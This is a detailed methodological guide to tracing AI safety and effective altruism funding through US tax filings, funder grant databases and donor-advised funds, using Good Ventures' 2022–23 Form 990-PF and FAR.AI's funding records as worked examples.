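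**Schedule B** lists large donors. A public charity generally reports everyone who gave at least $5,000. If it has broad public support, the threshold is $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions, whichever is greater. The IRS receives the donors' names, but the charity can remove them from the public copy.

Private foundations must disclose more than public charities. Form 990-PF lists every grant paid during the year, however small, and separately lists grants approved but not yet paid. The foundation's Schedule B, which names its donors, is also public. If Daniel, the independent researcher from the first example, received a $40,000 stipend, a private foundation would name him in its return, while a public charity would include him in a group of unnamed recipients.

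Organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby much more freely than charities. They file Form 990, report grants on the same schedules as charities, and describe their lobbying and political spending on Schedule C. Their donors' names are not public, and since 2020 these groups generally haven't had to give the names to the IRS either. The return of an AI policy advocacy group can therefore show how much it spent on lobbying but not who paid for it.

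Ordinary companies don't file a public return of this kind. If a donor gives to a public charity through an LLC, the only tax record of the gift is likely to be in the charity's Schedule B, without the company's name.

The UK equivalent is a charity's annual accounts. For example, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* reports £13.4 million in grants for the year to June 2025 and lists Open Philanthropy as the charity's main funder.

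### A January grant in a November return

A return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the filer's tax year ends. For a filer that uses the calendar year, the 2025 return was due on 15 May 2026. Filers can get a six-month extension just by asking. With the extension, the deadline was 16 November 2026, because the 15th was a Sunday.

A grant from 2 January 2025 could therefore be 16 months old when the IRS received the return, or 22 months old with the extension. A grant from 31 December 2025 would be in the same return but only 4 to 10 months old. As of early December 2026, the IRS has only recently received many of the 2025 returns.

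Good Ventures' tax year runs from July to June, so its return is due on 15 November, or 15 May with the extension. Its return for the year ending June 2023 was signed on 15 May 2024, the day of the extended deadline. By then, a grant it had paid in early July 2022 had gone unreported for 22 months.

Then the IRS has to release the return, which it does in batches, and other sites have to copy it. ProPublica says only that it updates regularly. The delay can be substantial. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation* (2026), a page from a company that sells tools to grant seekers, had data last updated in June 2026, but its newest return was for the year ending June 2024. ProPublica's page ends with the same year. A grant made in July 2024 would still have been missing from Grantable almost two years later.

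Some sites are faster. The *Good Ventures Foundation* page from Kindora, a similar company, lists grants that appear to come from the following year's return. Readers can also ask the filer for a copy, since US law requires charities and foundations to provide their three latest returns on request unless they already post them online. A state regulator may also have a copy. For example, Good Ventures sends its return to California's attorney general.

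### Five totals in one return

Good Ventures has newer returns, but the one for July 2022 to June 2023 is especially useful to compare with Open Philanthropy's database. Awards from that period are old enough that a publishing delay is unlikely to explain a missing entry.

Good Ventures Foundation's Form 990-PF for that year has at least five figures that someone could mistake for the foundation's total giving.

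| Figure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | $320.9 million | Money sent to recipients during the year |
| Charitable disbursements | $337.7 million | Grants paid, plus $16.7 million in administrative costs |
| Grants on the foundation's books | $369.4 million | Grants counted when the foundation commits to them |
| Total expenses | $423.4 million | Grants on the books, plus taxes and other costs |
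| Approved for future payment | $134.7 million | Promises the foundation had not yet paid |

ProPublica's summary of the return shows charitable disbursements and total expenses, but not grants paid, which are listed on the return itself. Using total expenses instead would overstate the year's grant payments by 32%, partly because they include $33.3 million in taxes.

The $134.7 million is easy to count twice. For example, the foundation lists $1,533,869 in grants paid to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and $3,282,841 for future payment, both for AI policy. When the foundation pays the $3,282,841, it will appear again in a later list of grants paid. A researcher studying several years can avoid double counting by adding up either payments or new commitments, but not both.

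The list for future payment also doesn't include everything the foundation owes. Its balance sheet shows $188.2 million in unpaid grants at the end of June 2023. The two most likely differ because the list covers only grants approved during that year, while the balance sheet also includes the unpaid part of older ones.

The return also shows that Good Ventures recovered $2.2 million of grants it had paid in earlier years, though the summary line doesn't name the recipients that returned the money. A database of awards wouldn't include these recoveries unless someone changed the original entries.

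The foundation had two donors that year. Moskovitz gave $1.91 billion, nearly all of it in publicly traded shares on 15 June 2023. The Future of Life Institute gave $161,864, and Schedule B lists no purpose for the gift. Moskovitz's contribution was about six times what the foundation paid in grants, so most of it was probably for later years. Counting it as money that reached charitable projects would badly overstate his giving for 2023.

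### Looking for AI safety grants

The return has no column for causes, so readers have to identify a grant's cause from the recipient's name and the purpose line. Searching the purpose lines for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" finds 32 grants to organisations, worth $19.6 million. It also finds $1.7 million awarded through an AI fellowship programme to 25 people, including Adam Gleave, who now runs FAR.AI.

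The search misses larger sums. The Center for AI Safety received $9.2 million in two grants, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government, received $11.8 million in one. All three purpose lines read only "general support". Georgetown University received $17.9 million for its Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that studies AI, but the purpose line has only the center's name. RAND, a large research organisation, received $26.7 million in four payments of general support.

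These four recipients received a total of $65.6 million, more than three times as much as the search found. Adding all of it to an AI safety total would be wrong because RAND, for example, works on subjects ranging from health care to defence. The purpose lines don't show how much of the money was for AI safety.

A search can also find the wrong grants. The 32 include $16,500 for a university course on the philosophy of AI, which may have little to do with safety. Similar names can also mislead. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation often called ARC, received $1.25 million. A few lines further down, ARC Research Institute, which does biomedical research, received $3 million for general support.

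Good Ventures Foundation paid $5.87 million in four grants whose stated purpose was the "EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund". The two funds supported different kinds of work, and the return doesn't divide the money between them, so finding how much Good Ventures gave the Long-Term Future Fund that year requires another source.

The law requires more detail about grants to recipients that aren't charities. Metaculus, a forecasting company, received $4.25 million that year, and Modulo Research, a company working on AI safety, received $257,049. For grants like these, a foundation must make sure the recipient spends the money as agreed, and must attach a statement to its return that includes the date of the grant and how much the recipient has spent. Readers can therefore find more about a company's grant in the attachments than in the purpose line.

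### Charities with two names

Form 990-PF lists recipients' names and addresses but not their tax numbers, so it is easy to miss grants when a charity changes its name. For example, Good Ventures' return lists Effective Ventures Foundation USA under both its current name and its former name, Centre for Effective Altruism USA, with the same address.

| Name in the return | Number of grants | Total paid |
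|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism USA | 4 | $13.6 million |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | 5 | $4.9 million |

A search for only the new name would miss 74% of the money. It would find $769,680 for AI policy work by Longview Philanthropy, a project the charity sponsored, but not $250,000 for the Harvard AI Safety Team's office. The British charity also appears under both its old and new names.

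Conversely, when a sponsored project becomes independent, sorting grants by recipient could make a long-standing grantee look new. In 2022–23, Good Ventures paid $1.2 million to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) for 80,000 Hours, then one of the charity's projects. The charity says 80,000 Hours finished separating from it in March 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI had done the same in November 2024. Both now appear in foundation returns under their own names.

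Some fiscal sponsors are harder to recognise by name as recipients of AI safety money. The Players Philanthropy Fund received seven grants worth $1.48 million from Good Ventures in 2022–23. One paid for research on misalignment in language models and another for a database of AI incidents, together worth $563,693. The others included funding for essay contests and $788,000 for starting animal charities. The purpose lines for these grants are clear enough to tell the projects apart.

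### Matching payments to awards

Several payments in the 2022–23 return match awards in Open Philanthropy's voluntary database, though often under different names.

| Award in the database | Payments in the return | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, $1,960,000, June 2022 | Rethink Priorities, $1,960,000 | Fiscal sponsor, and payment in the next tax year |
| BlueDot Impact, $2,009,000, June 2022 | Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, $2,009,000 | Different legal recipient, and payment in the next tax year |
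| Constellation, $3,000,000 | Redwood Research Group, $3,000,000 | Redwood hosted the project |
| Effective Ventures office space, $1,835,390, December 2022 | $1,402,854 paid and $457,503 still to pay | Instalments and exchange rates |
| AI fellowship, 2022 class, $1,840,000, April 2022 | 25 people, $1,712,368 | Individual payments, probably to several classes |

The Epoch match is the most certain, because Epoch's name appears in the purpose line. The award is dated June 2022, but the foundation must have paid it after its new tax year began on 1 July. The foundation signed the return in May 2024, 23 months after the award. Someone comparing one year's awards with the same year's tax return would find the award but no payment.

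The match for BlueDot's grant is easy to miss because the return lists the recipient as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC and the purpose only as "general support". The unusual amount, $2,009,000, is the best clue that the entries are for the same grant.

Open Philanthropy lists the $3 million under Constellation's coworking space, while the return lists Redwood as the recipient and describes a co-working space for people concerned with humanity's long-run future. These are almost certainly the same grant. Redwood is an AI safety lab, so someone who looked only at the recipient and the amount might add the full $3 million to its research budget.

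The Effective Ventures office grant went to the UK charity in two parts totaling $1,860,357, which is 1.4% more than the award. The difference is probably because the charity was owed pounds and their dollar value changed after the award date. Small differences like this shouldn't rule out a match.

The fellowship records match less closely because the database has one entry for the whole 2022 class, while the return lists every student the foundation paid that year. Fellowships last several years, so the 25 people probably come from several classes, and the similar totals are a coincidence. The return is the better source for how much each person received in a given year, and the database for how much Open Philanthropy committed to each class.

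Some awards have no matching payment. Open Philanthropy lists $5.3 million in general support for Redwood in 2023, but Redwood's only grant in the return is the $3 million for the coworking space. The foundation might have paid the other grant after June 2023, which the next return would show, or another entity might have paid it. Another payer could be much harder to find, because Open Philanthropy also used a public charity and donor-advised funds.

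The return mentions one related organisation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) under common control with the foundation. Good Ventures reported no transfers to it that year. Any grants the fund made would be in its own Form 990.

### Newer awards and the next two returns

Kindora labels its newest Good Ventures grants "2026", but they almost certainly come from the return covering July 2024 to June 2025. These grants include $6.6 million and $2.7 million for 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy lists the same amounts for general support in October 2024 and marketing in 2025. A chart that used Kindora's label would put the October 2024 award in 2026.

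Kindora's list also includes grants paid in instalments. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, received $3,038,300 and $1,520,150 for the same winter 2024–25 cohort. An award database might show these as one grant of about $4.56 million, in which case counting payments would give one more grant than counting awards, for the same total amount.

Kindora's list, which is in order of size, starting at $10.5 million, omits several of the largest awards from June 2025. The missing awards include $25.6 million for BlueDot, $10.9 million for OpenMined to develop secure ways of testing language models, and $8.3 million for the Center for a New American Security, all of which appear on Good Ventures' own grants list.

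The foundation probably paid for them after its tax year ended on 30 June. If so, they will be in the return for the year to June 2026, which isn't due until May 2027 with the extension. BlueDot's grant was in Good Ventures' voluntary list by November 2025, so the tax return could come out about a year and a half later.

### Searching and downloading returns

The safest way to find an organisation's return is to search by its employer identification number, which stays the same when its name changes. Good Ventures Foundation's number is 46-1008520. Entering it in Nonprofit Explorer leads to a page with the foundation's yearly totals and links to its returns.

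A reader looking for individual grants needs the full return, since the summary has only totals. In Good Ventures' 2022–23 return, the two lists of grants are in Part XIV.

ProPublica offers many returns both as PDFs and as XML files, which a computer can read more reliably. XML is available only for returns filed electronically, but US law now requires nearly all charities and foundations to file that way. The IRS offers both formats in bulk, and ProPublica has an API for retrieving many organisations' records at once.

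Nonprofit Explorer also has a full-text search, so a reader can start from the recipient. Searching for "Manifold for Charity", Manifund's legal name, can turn up foundations and charities that listed it as a grantee. This is probably the best use of tax returns in studying AI safety funding, because it can reveal funders that have no database and have never announced a grant. It misses donors who gave personally or through ordinary companies.

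Searching for a project's everyday name is less reliable and would miss Constellation's grant, for example. A careful search includes the project's current and former fiscal sponsors, then excludes grants for the sponsors' other projects from the total.

Commercial sites can be convenient for a first look, but their extracts contain mistakes, so their totals and rankings need checking against the return. For example, Grantable reports 493 grants worth $357.5 million for the year to June 2024, but almost all of its ten "top recipients" for that year come from the beginning of the alphabet. This suggests that the ranking used only the first part of the list.

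The return can also contain mistakes. Good Ventures' 2022–23 return lists the purpose of a $901,652 grant to a French animal welfare group as "farm animal warfare". Filers sign under penalties of perjury, which gives them a strong reason to report the right amounts but doesn't prevent typing errors or make a vague purpose line more informative.

Filers can correct a return by submitting an amended one. ProPublica warns that its page may not reflect the amendment and that duplicate download links may mean an organisation has filed again. Anyone using bulk data should check for two returns covering the same tax year and use the corrected figures, because adding both together would count the organisation's grants twice.

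## Combining the records: where they agree and conflict

Finding out how much money an organisation received usually requires several of these records, and their totals rarely match. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, is a good example. It has received money through Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, started under a fiscal sponsor, and now makes grants of its own. The total it received in 2025 could be about $15 million or more than $36 million, depending on how a reader dates the grants.

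### Four totals for one year

Most of the difference comes from Coefficient Giving's three-year, $28,675,000 grant from September 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's entry, the money is for a larger technical team, internships and fellowships, and a new governance team. FAR.AI describes the same plans in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and reports over $30 million in commitments for 2025, but doesn't give the size of this grant. The reported total supports the copied amount, because the other 2025 awards in the public lists total less than $8 million.

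One of those awards is $6.7 million for field-building, which Longterm Wiki dates to April 2025. The other is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000, made up of a $200,000 early award and a $719,000 matching pledge. Counting everything by award date gives a total of $36.3 million, or $35.6 million without the pledge.

Spreading each award evenly over its term gives a much lower figure. A third of the September grant is $9.56 million. Older awards now count too: Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists $2,160,000 over three years, which adds $720,000, and Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists $1,800,000 over two, which adds $900,000. Good Ventures also lists $2,420,253 over two years for communications and outreach, which adds $1.21 million if 2025 was one of those years. The April 2025 field-building grant adds $3.35 million if it had a two-year term like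 its predecessor. With the $200,000 early award, the total is then about $15.9 million, or $19.3 million if the April grant was for a single year.

Prorating by month would lower the figure again. If the September grant's 36-month term began with the award, only four of those months fell in 2025, and their share of the grant is $3.2 million.

The payments come from Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a page that collects grants to FAR.AI from its funders' tax returns.

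| Rule | FAR.AI's 2025 total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Award date, with the matching pledge | $36.3 million | The whole September 2025 grant |
| Award date, without the matching pledge | $35.6 million | The whole September 2025 grant |
| Equal yearly shares | About $15.9 million | A third of the September 2025 grant |
| Payments labelled 2025 | $15.4 million | A $12 million grant from June 2024 |

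The two lowest totals have almost no money in common, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. The payments don't seem to include any of the September grant. The yearly shares leave out the $12 million, which has no stated term and which FAR.AI received to give away.

### Tracing the payments

The largest payment is $14,420,253 from National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that runs donor-advised funds. Its stated purpose is "public, societal benefit", so a search for AI grants would miss it. Two awards, the $2,420,253 for communications and the $12,000,000 in Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, add up to exactly this amount, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

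If the match is right, FAR.AI received all the money for a two-year communications grant within one tax year. Dividing a grant equally across its years is therefore a poor guide to when the money arrives, and only a guess at when the organisation spends it.

The label "2025" is also imprecise, because Grantable's years seem to follow each payer's tax year. For example, Open Philanthropy awarded $50,000 for a research prize in December 2022, but Grantable labels Good Ventures' payment for it 2023. Some of the $14.4 million may therefore have reached FAR.AI in the second half of 2024.

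Good Ventures is listed as the payer for only $1.37 million, or 4% of the $31.5 million in the table for 2022 to 2025. But grants that Open Philanthropy recommended make up at least 52% of the total if we include National Philanthropic Trust's payment and $625,000 that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid in 2022. The $625,000 equals the amount of an Open Philanthropy award for general support from that December.

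The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's later payments are harder to attribute to a particular adviser. It paid FAR.AI $4.19 million in 2023 and $6.02 million in 2024, both for "Sciences". Because the foundation also holds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donor-advised fund, either payment could combine grants that two advisers chose.

Some of the smaller payments need care as well:

- Players Philanthropy Fund paid $786,933 in two payments. According to *We are committed to transparency*, a page on FAR.AI's website, this charity was FAR.AI's fiscal sponsor for most of 2022. It was probably passing on money that it already held for FAR.AI, so anyone who has counted the original gifts should leave these payments out.
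- Manifold for Charity (Manifund) paid $400,100 in 2023 for the computing and other costs of research by Ethan Perez. A search of Manifund for FAR.AI's name might not find it.
- Effective Ventures Foundation USA paid $236,240 in two payments. These could be Long-Term Future Fund grants, since Effective Ventures housed EA Funds, but the charity sponsored other grantmakers too.

### What the FAR.AI records leave unexplained

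FAR.AI's "over $30 million" is consistent with $36.3 million, but an organisation announcing its fundraising would normally use the bigger number. The announcement also lists three more principal supporters without giving amounts (Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund), and their money should make the total even higher. FAR.AI may have left out the April grant because it had already announced it, or the amount in the copied entry may be out of date.

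None of those three supporters appears under its own name among the 14 payers in Grantable's table. Good Ventures has given millions to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so part of the center's support for FAR.AI may have come from Good Ventures and could be counted twice.

The payment records for 2025 are almost certainly incomplete. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid FAR.AI in each of the three previous years but has no entry for 2025, most likely because Grantable doesn't have the foundation's return yet.

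FAR.AI's own returns are a partial check. Kindora's *FAR AI INC* lists $8.1 million in revenue for 2023, while the payments that Grantable labels 2023 come to $6.4 million. Individual donors, foreign funders, consulting fees and mismatched tax years could all contribute to the difference. (Kindora's page needs checking against the return. It gives FAR.AI a "program expense ratio" of 7,713%, and its total for foundation grants is smaller than the first grant total on its list.)

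FAR.AI has posted its returns for 2022 through 2024, but not yet for 2025. Even the 2025 return may not show how much money arrived. Under US accounting rules, a charity generally counts an unconditional promise as revenue in the year the funder makes it, even if the payments take several years. FAR.AI could therefore report most of the $28.7 million for 2025 after receiving only part of it.

### A procedure for merging

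The FAR.AI example suggests an order of work for anyone combining records.

1. Choose which stage to count and how to date it. Award dates suit a study of funders' decisions, while payments suit a study of what recipients had in the bank. Conditional money, such as a matching pledge, belongs in its own column.
2. Save a copy of every source and note the date.
3. List each recipient's names. This means the everyday name, the legal name, any former names, the employer identification number, and every fiscal sponsor with the years it served.
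4. Link entries that describe the same money. Exact amounts are the best clue, followed by purpose lines and dates. If nothing matches, try sums of two or three awards, since a tax return can combine them.
5. Remove money that both a fund and its backer list.
6. Publish the total with the date of the copies, the rule for dating grants, and a list of entries that matched nothing.

Saving copies matters because funders change old entries. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* listed a grant at $2,400,000. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists what is almost certainly the same grant at $680,000, with a note that the amount changed in September 2025. Two researchers who downloaded the list six months apart could therefore correctly report 2024 funding for FAR.AI that differs by $1.72 million. The tax data support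 the later figure, since Good Ventures paid FAR.AI $676,180 for work on AI alignment and safety in the following tax year.

Linking matching entries is better than deleting one, because the award has the best description, the payment has the legal payer, and a later reader may want to check the match. A column for confidence in each match also helps. The match for National Philanthropic Trust's payment is close to certain, but the one for Good Ventures' $676,180 is only probable because the amount and purpose differ slightly.

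Adding up grant lists counts money twice when one funder gives to another. Suppose a foundation gives away $10 million, including $4 million to a small fund. The fund raises another $2 million from the public and grants out all $6 million. The two lists add up to $16 million, but donors gave only $12 million. Someone studying donors would get $12 million by keeping the foundation's full $10 million and counting only $2 million from the fund. Someone studying final recipients would get the same total by keeping the fund's full $6 million and dropping the $4 million grant from the foundation's list.

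Open Philanthropy funded FAR.AI's regranting programme with $12 million, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page. The programme's grants include one to Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley for work on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems. To avoid double counting, a total for the field should include either the $12 million or the grants FAR.AI makes with it. A study of FAR.AI's own research budget should exclude both.

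Timing complicates this step. If a fund receives $4 million in December and spends it over the next two years, subtracting the whole amount from the first year's grants could produce a negative number. The subtraction works better over several years, or grant by grant if the fund names the source of each one.

### Why the latest year looks low

Suppose a funder gives $10 million every month and publishes each grant three months later. On 31 December its list includes $90 million for the current year and $120 million for the year before. A chart of these totals would show a 25% fall, although the funder's giving has not changed.

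Real delays can be much longer. In a comment on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, a reader compared the figures for EA Funds' Global Health and Development Fund before and after an update. On 20 December 2023, they showed $4.8 million for 2022 and nothing for 2023. After the update, they showed $11 million and $3.4 million. Almost a year after 2022 ended, more than half of that year's money was still missing from the figures, and the reader complained that the website hadn't warned anyone.

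A single large payment can keep a year's total high even when returns are missing. FAR.AI received more in 2025 than in any other year in Grantable's table, but the money came from four payers, compared with nine in 2024. A sudden drop in the number of payers is often a better sign of missing returns than the total.

### Estimating completeness from saved copies

Old copies of a database make it possible to correct for the delay. The formula is:

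*Estimated final total = published sum ÷ share normally published by that age*

Researchers can calculate the share from earlier years by dividing each year's total in a copy saved at the same age by that year's total in a much later copy. The example below uses invented figures for a researcher working in March 2026.

| Grants made in | In the copy from the following March | In the copy from March 2026 | Share published by the following March |
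|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $45 million | $60 million | 75% |
| 2024 | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |
| 2025 | $150 million | $150 million | Unknown |

If the $150 million already public is 75% of the 2025 money, the final total will be $200 million. If it is only 60%, the total will be $250 million. The range of $200 million to $250 million may be a little low, because more grants from 2024 could still appear and reduce the 60% figure.

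This method estimates what the funder will eventually publish, so it omits any grants the funder never discloses. If those make up a tenth of its giving, dividing by 0.9 as well raises the range to about $222–278 million.

The formula assumes that the funder publishes at its usual speed. Coefficient Giving has moved to separate fund lists, so shares from the old spreadsheet may be unreliable for the new entries.

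It also assumes that giving follows its usual pattern within the year. Suppose the funder with the three-month delay gives half of its money in the last quarter. Only 50% of the year's money is then public on 31 December, and a researcher who divides by the usual 75% gets an estimate that is a third too low. Estimates from Coefficient Giving's 2026 lists could be wrong for the same reason, since it committed $352 million in August alone.

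Downward revisions cause the opposite error. The 2024 alignment grant to FAR.AI was publicly listed at more than three times its later amount, which would give a "share published" of 353%. The formula is also useless when nothing is public yet. For the Global Health and Development Fund in December 2023, it would have given an estimate of zero, whatever the share.

Very large grants are best handled separately. Recipients often announce them, so a researcher can add them by hand and use the formula for the rest.

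### What outside compilers did

Vipul Naik began one of the earliest combined lists, the Donations List Website, in 2017. It covers foundations and individual donors, many of them from the effective altruism community. In *Donations list website tutorial and request for feedback*, Rice describes its main weaknesses: an arbitrary update schedule, different names for the same cause, and incomplete data for some large foundations. The site has separate pages for an organisation as a donor and as a recipient. Rice used the data to look for money that went from Open Philanthropy to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute through an intermediary, which a list of direct grants wouldn't show.

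A later site, OpenBook, took most of its roughly 4,000 grants from Naik's list, so agreement between the two sites is weak evidence that a figure is right. *Openbook new EA grants database* explains that OpenBook's makers added a year of newer grants and removed some gifts by the Gates Foundation and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin that had dominated the data.

Brian Foerster's *EA Grants Database*, from February 2026, uses a script to collect the grant data that the main funders publish. On launch day, a reader noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although at least one of the new fund lists had later ones. Foerster fixed this within hours. The gap is a further hint that Open Philanthropy's old file ended around September 2025. Another reader found that the smallest "grants" were errors in how the script read the data, and Foerster corrected those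 too. A script makes a database easy to keep current, but it can fail without any sign when a funder redesigns its website.

Jacco's November 2025 series was meant to show a trend. It combined the databases of EA Funds, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. Jacco adjusted all amounts to 2025 dollars and removed Open Philanthropy grants that were repeated in the other databases. This method was more careful than that of the 2022 series it updated, which seems to have dropped every GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy helped fund, including the other donors' shares.

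The estimate for 2025 was the weak point. GiveWell's data looked complete up to June, so Jacco excluded the later grants and doubled the rest. The result was about $155 million below the $350 million that GiveWell expected to grant. Doubling would also have underestimated Coefficient Giving's 2025 awards to FAR.AI, which came to $35.4 million. It would have turned the April award of $6.7 million into $13.4 million.

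Jacco's later revision, which removed the apparent decline in giving, used higher totals for both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and added Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. One commenter argued that any fixed list of funders will miss growth elsewhere, so it might be better to add up what each charity received. Someone who had written earlier posts on historical funding replied that they were still interested in doing this but had found the data much harder to get than expected. FAR.AI's records suggest why, since they show 14 payers for a single recipient and several totals that still don't agree.

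Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, relied on a survey of organisations that raise or direct money, not on grant databases. They found growth of about 10%, from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2024. Their figure for Open Philanthropy was between $600 million and $700 million depending on the method, a range as wide as the whole increase. The growth outside Open Philanthropy, from about $400 million to $500 million, is therefore the firmer finding. Jacco's original sources would largely have missed this growth, because much of it came from Founders Pledge and a new funder, the Navigation Fund.

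A survey can include grants that no database shows, but readers have to trust the answers, and its coverage depends on who replies. The memo originally omitted Macroscopic Ventures, which gives about $30 million a year. Moore explained that attempts to reach it had failed. The memo now lists it among the large funders.

The follow-up, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), reports about $2 billion for 2025. It again lacks figures for Macroscopic and AISTOF, both of which fund AI safety, and the spreadsheet behind its totals is private. It estimates that about 30% of the money went to reducing global catastrophic risks, up from 20%, which implies a rise from roughly $240 million to $600 million. It gives no separate figure for AI.

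Moore's totals also combine figures that were dated by different rules. An anonymous donor gave the climate group Giving Green about $50 million in 2025, but Giving Green reported only about $30 million for that year because it planned to spread its grants over two years. A database of gifts would show the full amount in 2025.

The 2026 bulletin of AI safety funders covers the narrowest subject and is the most useful for this field. Its 2025 column adds up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving's public entries make up 72%. Several of the other rows are estimates. For AISTOF, the bulletin had only a fundraising total of $30 million over three years, so it lists a third of that, $10 million, for 2025. Its figure for Longview is $60 million, about twice Moore's. The difference is probably because Moore counts only money that passes through an organisation's own accounts, and Longview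 often advises donors who pay grantees directly.

The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are already out of date. Its forecast of $6 million for Manifund was double the first-half total of about $3 million, but Manifund had passed $7 million by the end of October. Its forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was about $30 million, but the fund's main round alone came to more than twice that. The bulletin is updated regularly and includes a request for corrections, so anyone quoting a figure should give the date of the version used.

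## Gifts that appear in none of the records, or without the donor's name

Some funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* don't publish a full list of their grants. Other gifts are missing from the public records because of how the donor paid. Usually one or two of three facts (who gave, who received and how much) are still public, and which ones depends largely on the payment method. The table shows what is public if neither the donor nor the recipient announces the gift.

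| Channel | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous gift to a US public charity | Missing | Public | Sometimes public, otherwise part of a total |
| Grant from a donor-advised fund | Missing | Public, if it is a US organisation that received more than $5,000 | Public, but sometimes merged with other donors' grants |
| Gift from one person to another | Missing | Missing | Missing |
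| Gift through an LLC | Missing | Missing from the payer's side | Sometimes in the recipient's return |
| Investment in a for-profit safety company | Often missing | Usually public | Often missing or estimated |
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Missing | Public | Usually part of a total |

### From anonymous gifts to company shares

When someone gives anonymously to a US public charity, usually only the donor's identity is hidden. A pooled fund can instead name its donors without saying what each one gave. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research. UK AISI names 15 backers, including six that joined after the launch, in an expansion that brought in £12 million. It says that OpenAI, one of the six, gave £5.6 million, so about £6.4 million came from other backers in unknown shares. AISTOF is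 also one of the six, so a list of its grants can include this gift but not the amount.

Gifts between individuals leave the least evidence. A large one may require a gift tax return, but the IRS keeps individuals' returns confidential. An organisation that pays stipends to individuals may at least publish a total. BlueDot Impact began making small grants in large numbers in 2026, many of them to individuals. On 1 November its website reported 1,181 rapid grants worth $3.5 million, but the *Bulletin* found only 851, worth $2.09 million, in the site's browsable list. The list was missing 28% of the grants and 40% of the money.

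**LLCs** have mattered much more since the AI company Anthropic chose one for its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. The company's stock market filing shows that it put 846.8 million shares into the fund, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values at about $74 billion. LLCs file no public return, so the public may never see a full list of the fund's gifts. Anthropic has promised more information about the fund's governance but has not announced a timetable for giving the money away.

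Grant lists omit investments, even those made for charitable reasons. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and then $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors in 2023. It later raised money as a company, in a first round that Manifund estimates at around $20 million. If the estimate is right, grant records cover only about a tenth of this funding.

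Coefficient Giving's grant lists could show its investments in AI safety companies as malaria funding. By default, it and Good Ventures give their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. If the grant lists include the donated shares but not the original investments, the money will appear under the wrong cause. The *Bulletin* reports that, according to the malaria charity, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

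Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The gift is public knowledge because Anthropic announced it, and it exceeds the $34.1 million Jaan Tallinn gave in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year. Canelakes classifies the gift as policy spending, not charity. Including it in a total for AI safety is as defensible as leaving it out, but the gift is so large that it is important to state which was done.

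A payment can also disappear from a record. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation it had announced a few days earlier and removed the row from its table. The fund had already paid the researcher an early Speculation Grant, which no longer appears in the table.

### A donor-advised grant seen from both ends

Suppose Nadia works at an AI company and gives shares worth $100,000 to a donor-advised fund in 2027. Her employer adds a matching $100,000 to the account. The account grows to $230,000, and in 2029 Nadia recommends that the sponsoring charity give $150,000 to an AI safety lab, which it agrees to do. That year another account holder at the charity, whom Nadia has never met, recommends a $40,000 grant to the same lab.

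The charity's 2027 return includes Nadia's shares in its total contributions. Schedule D of the return gives the number of donor-advised accounts, the total paid into them, the total paid out and their combined balance at the end of the year. The 2029 return lists the lab on Schedule I with a single amount, $190,000, and a purpose such as "general support".

The lab's 2029 return also includes the $190,000 in its contributions. The lab reports the sponsoring charity to the IRS as the donor, and can remove even that name from the public copy. Nadia's name doesn't appear in the return.

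A reader with both returns can work out that $190,000 reached the lab through this sponsor, but not who gave it. Nadia's $100,000 gift two years earlier matches no entry on the 2029 list, and a large sponsor may have thousands of accounts. Even the donors' names wouldn't help, because neither return links a grant to the account it came from.

The lab may know Nadia's name if she lets the sponsor pass it on. Otherwise, the public will learn of the gift only if she mentions it. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, for example, a former tech startup employee writes that a donor-advised fund might hold the majority of their lifetime donations, which no tax return would have revealed.

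These accounts also have no annual payout requirement, so money can sit in them for years. Counting Nadia's $200,000 as AI safety funding in 2027 would have recorded the gift two years early and overstated it by $50,000. At that point, she could still have given all of it to another cause, such as an animal shelter.

### Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and Founders Pledge

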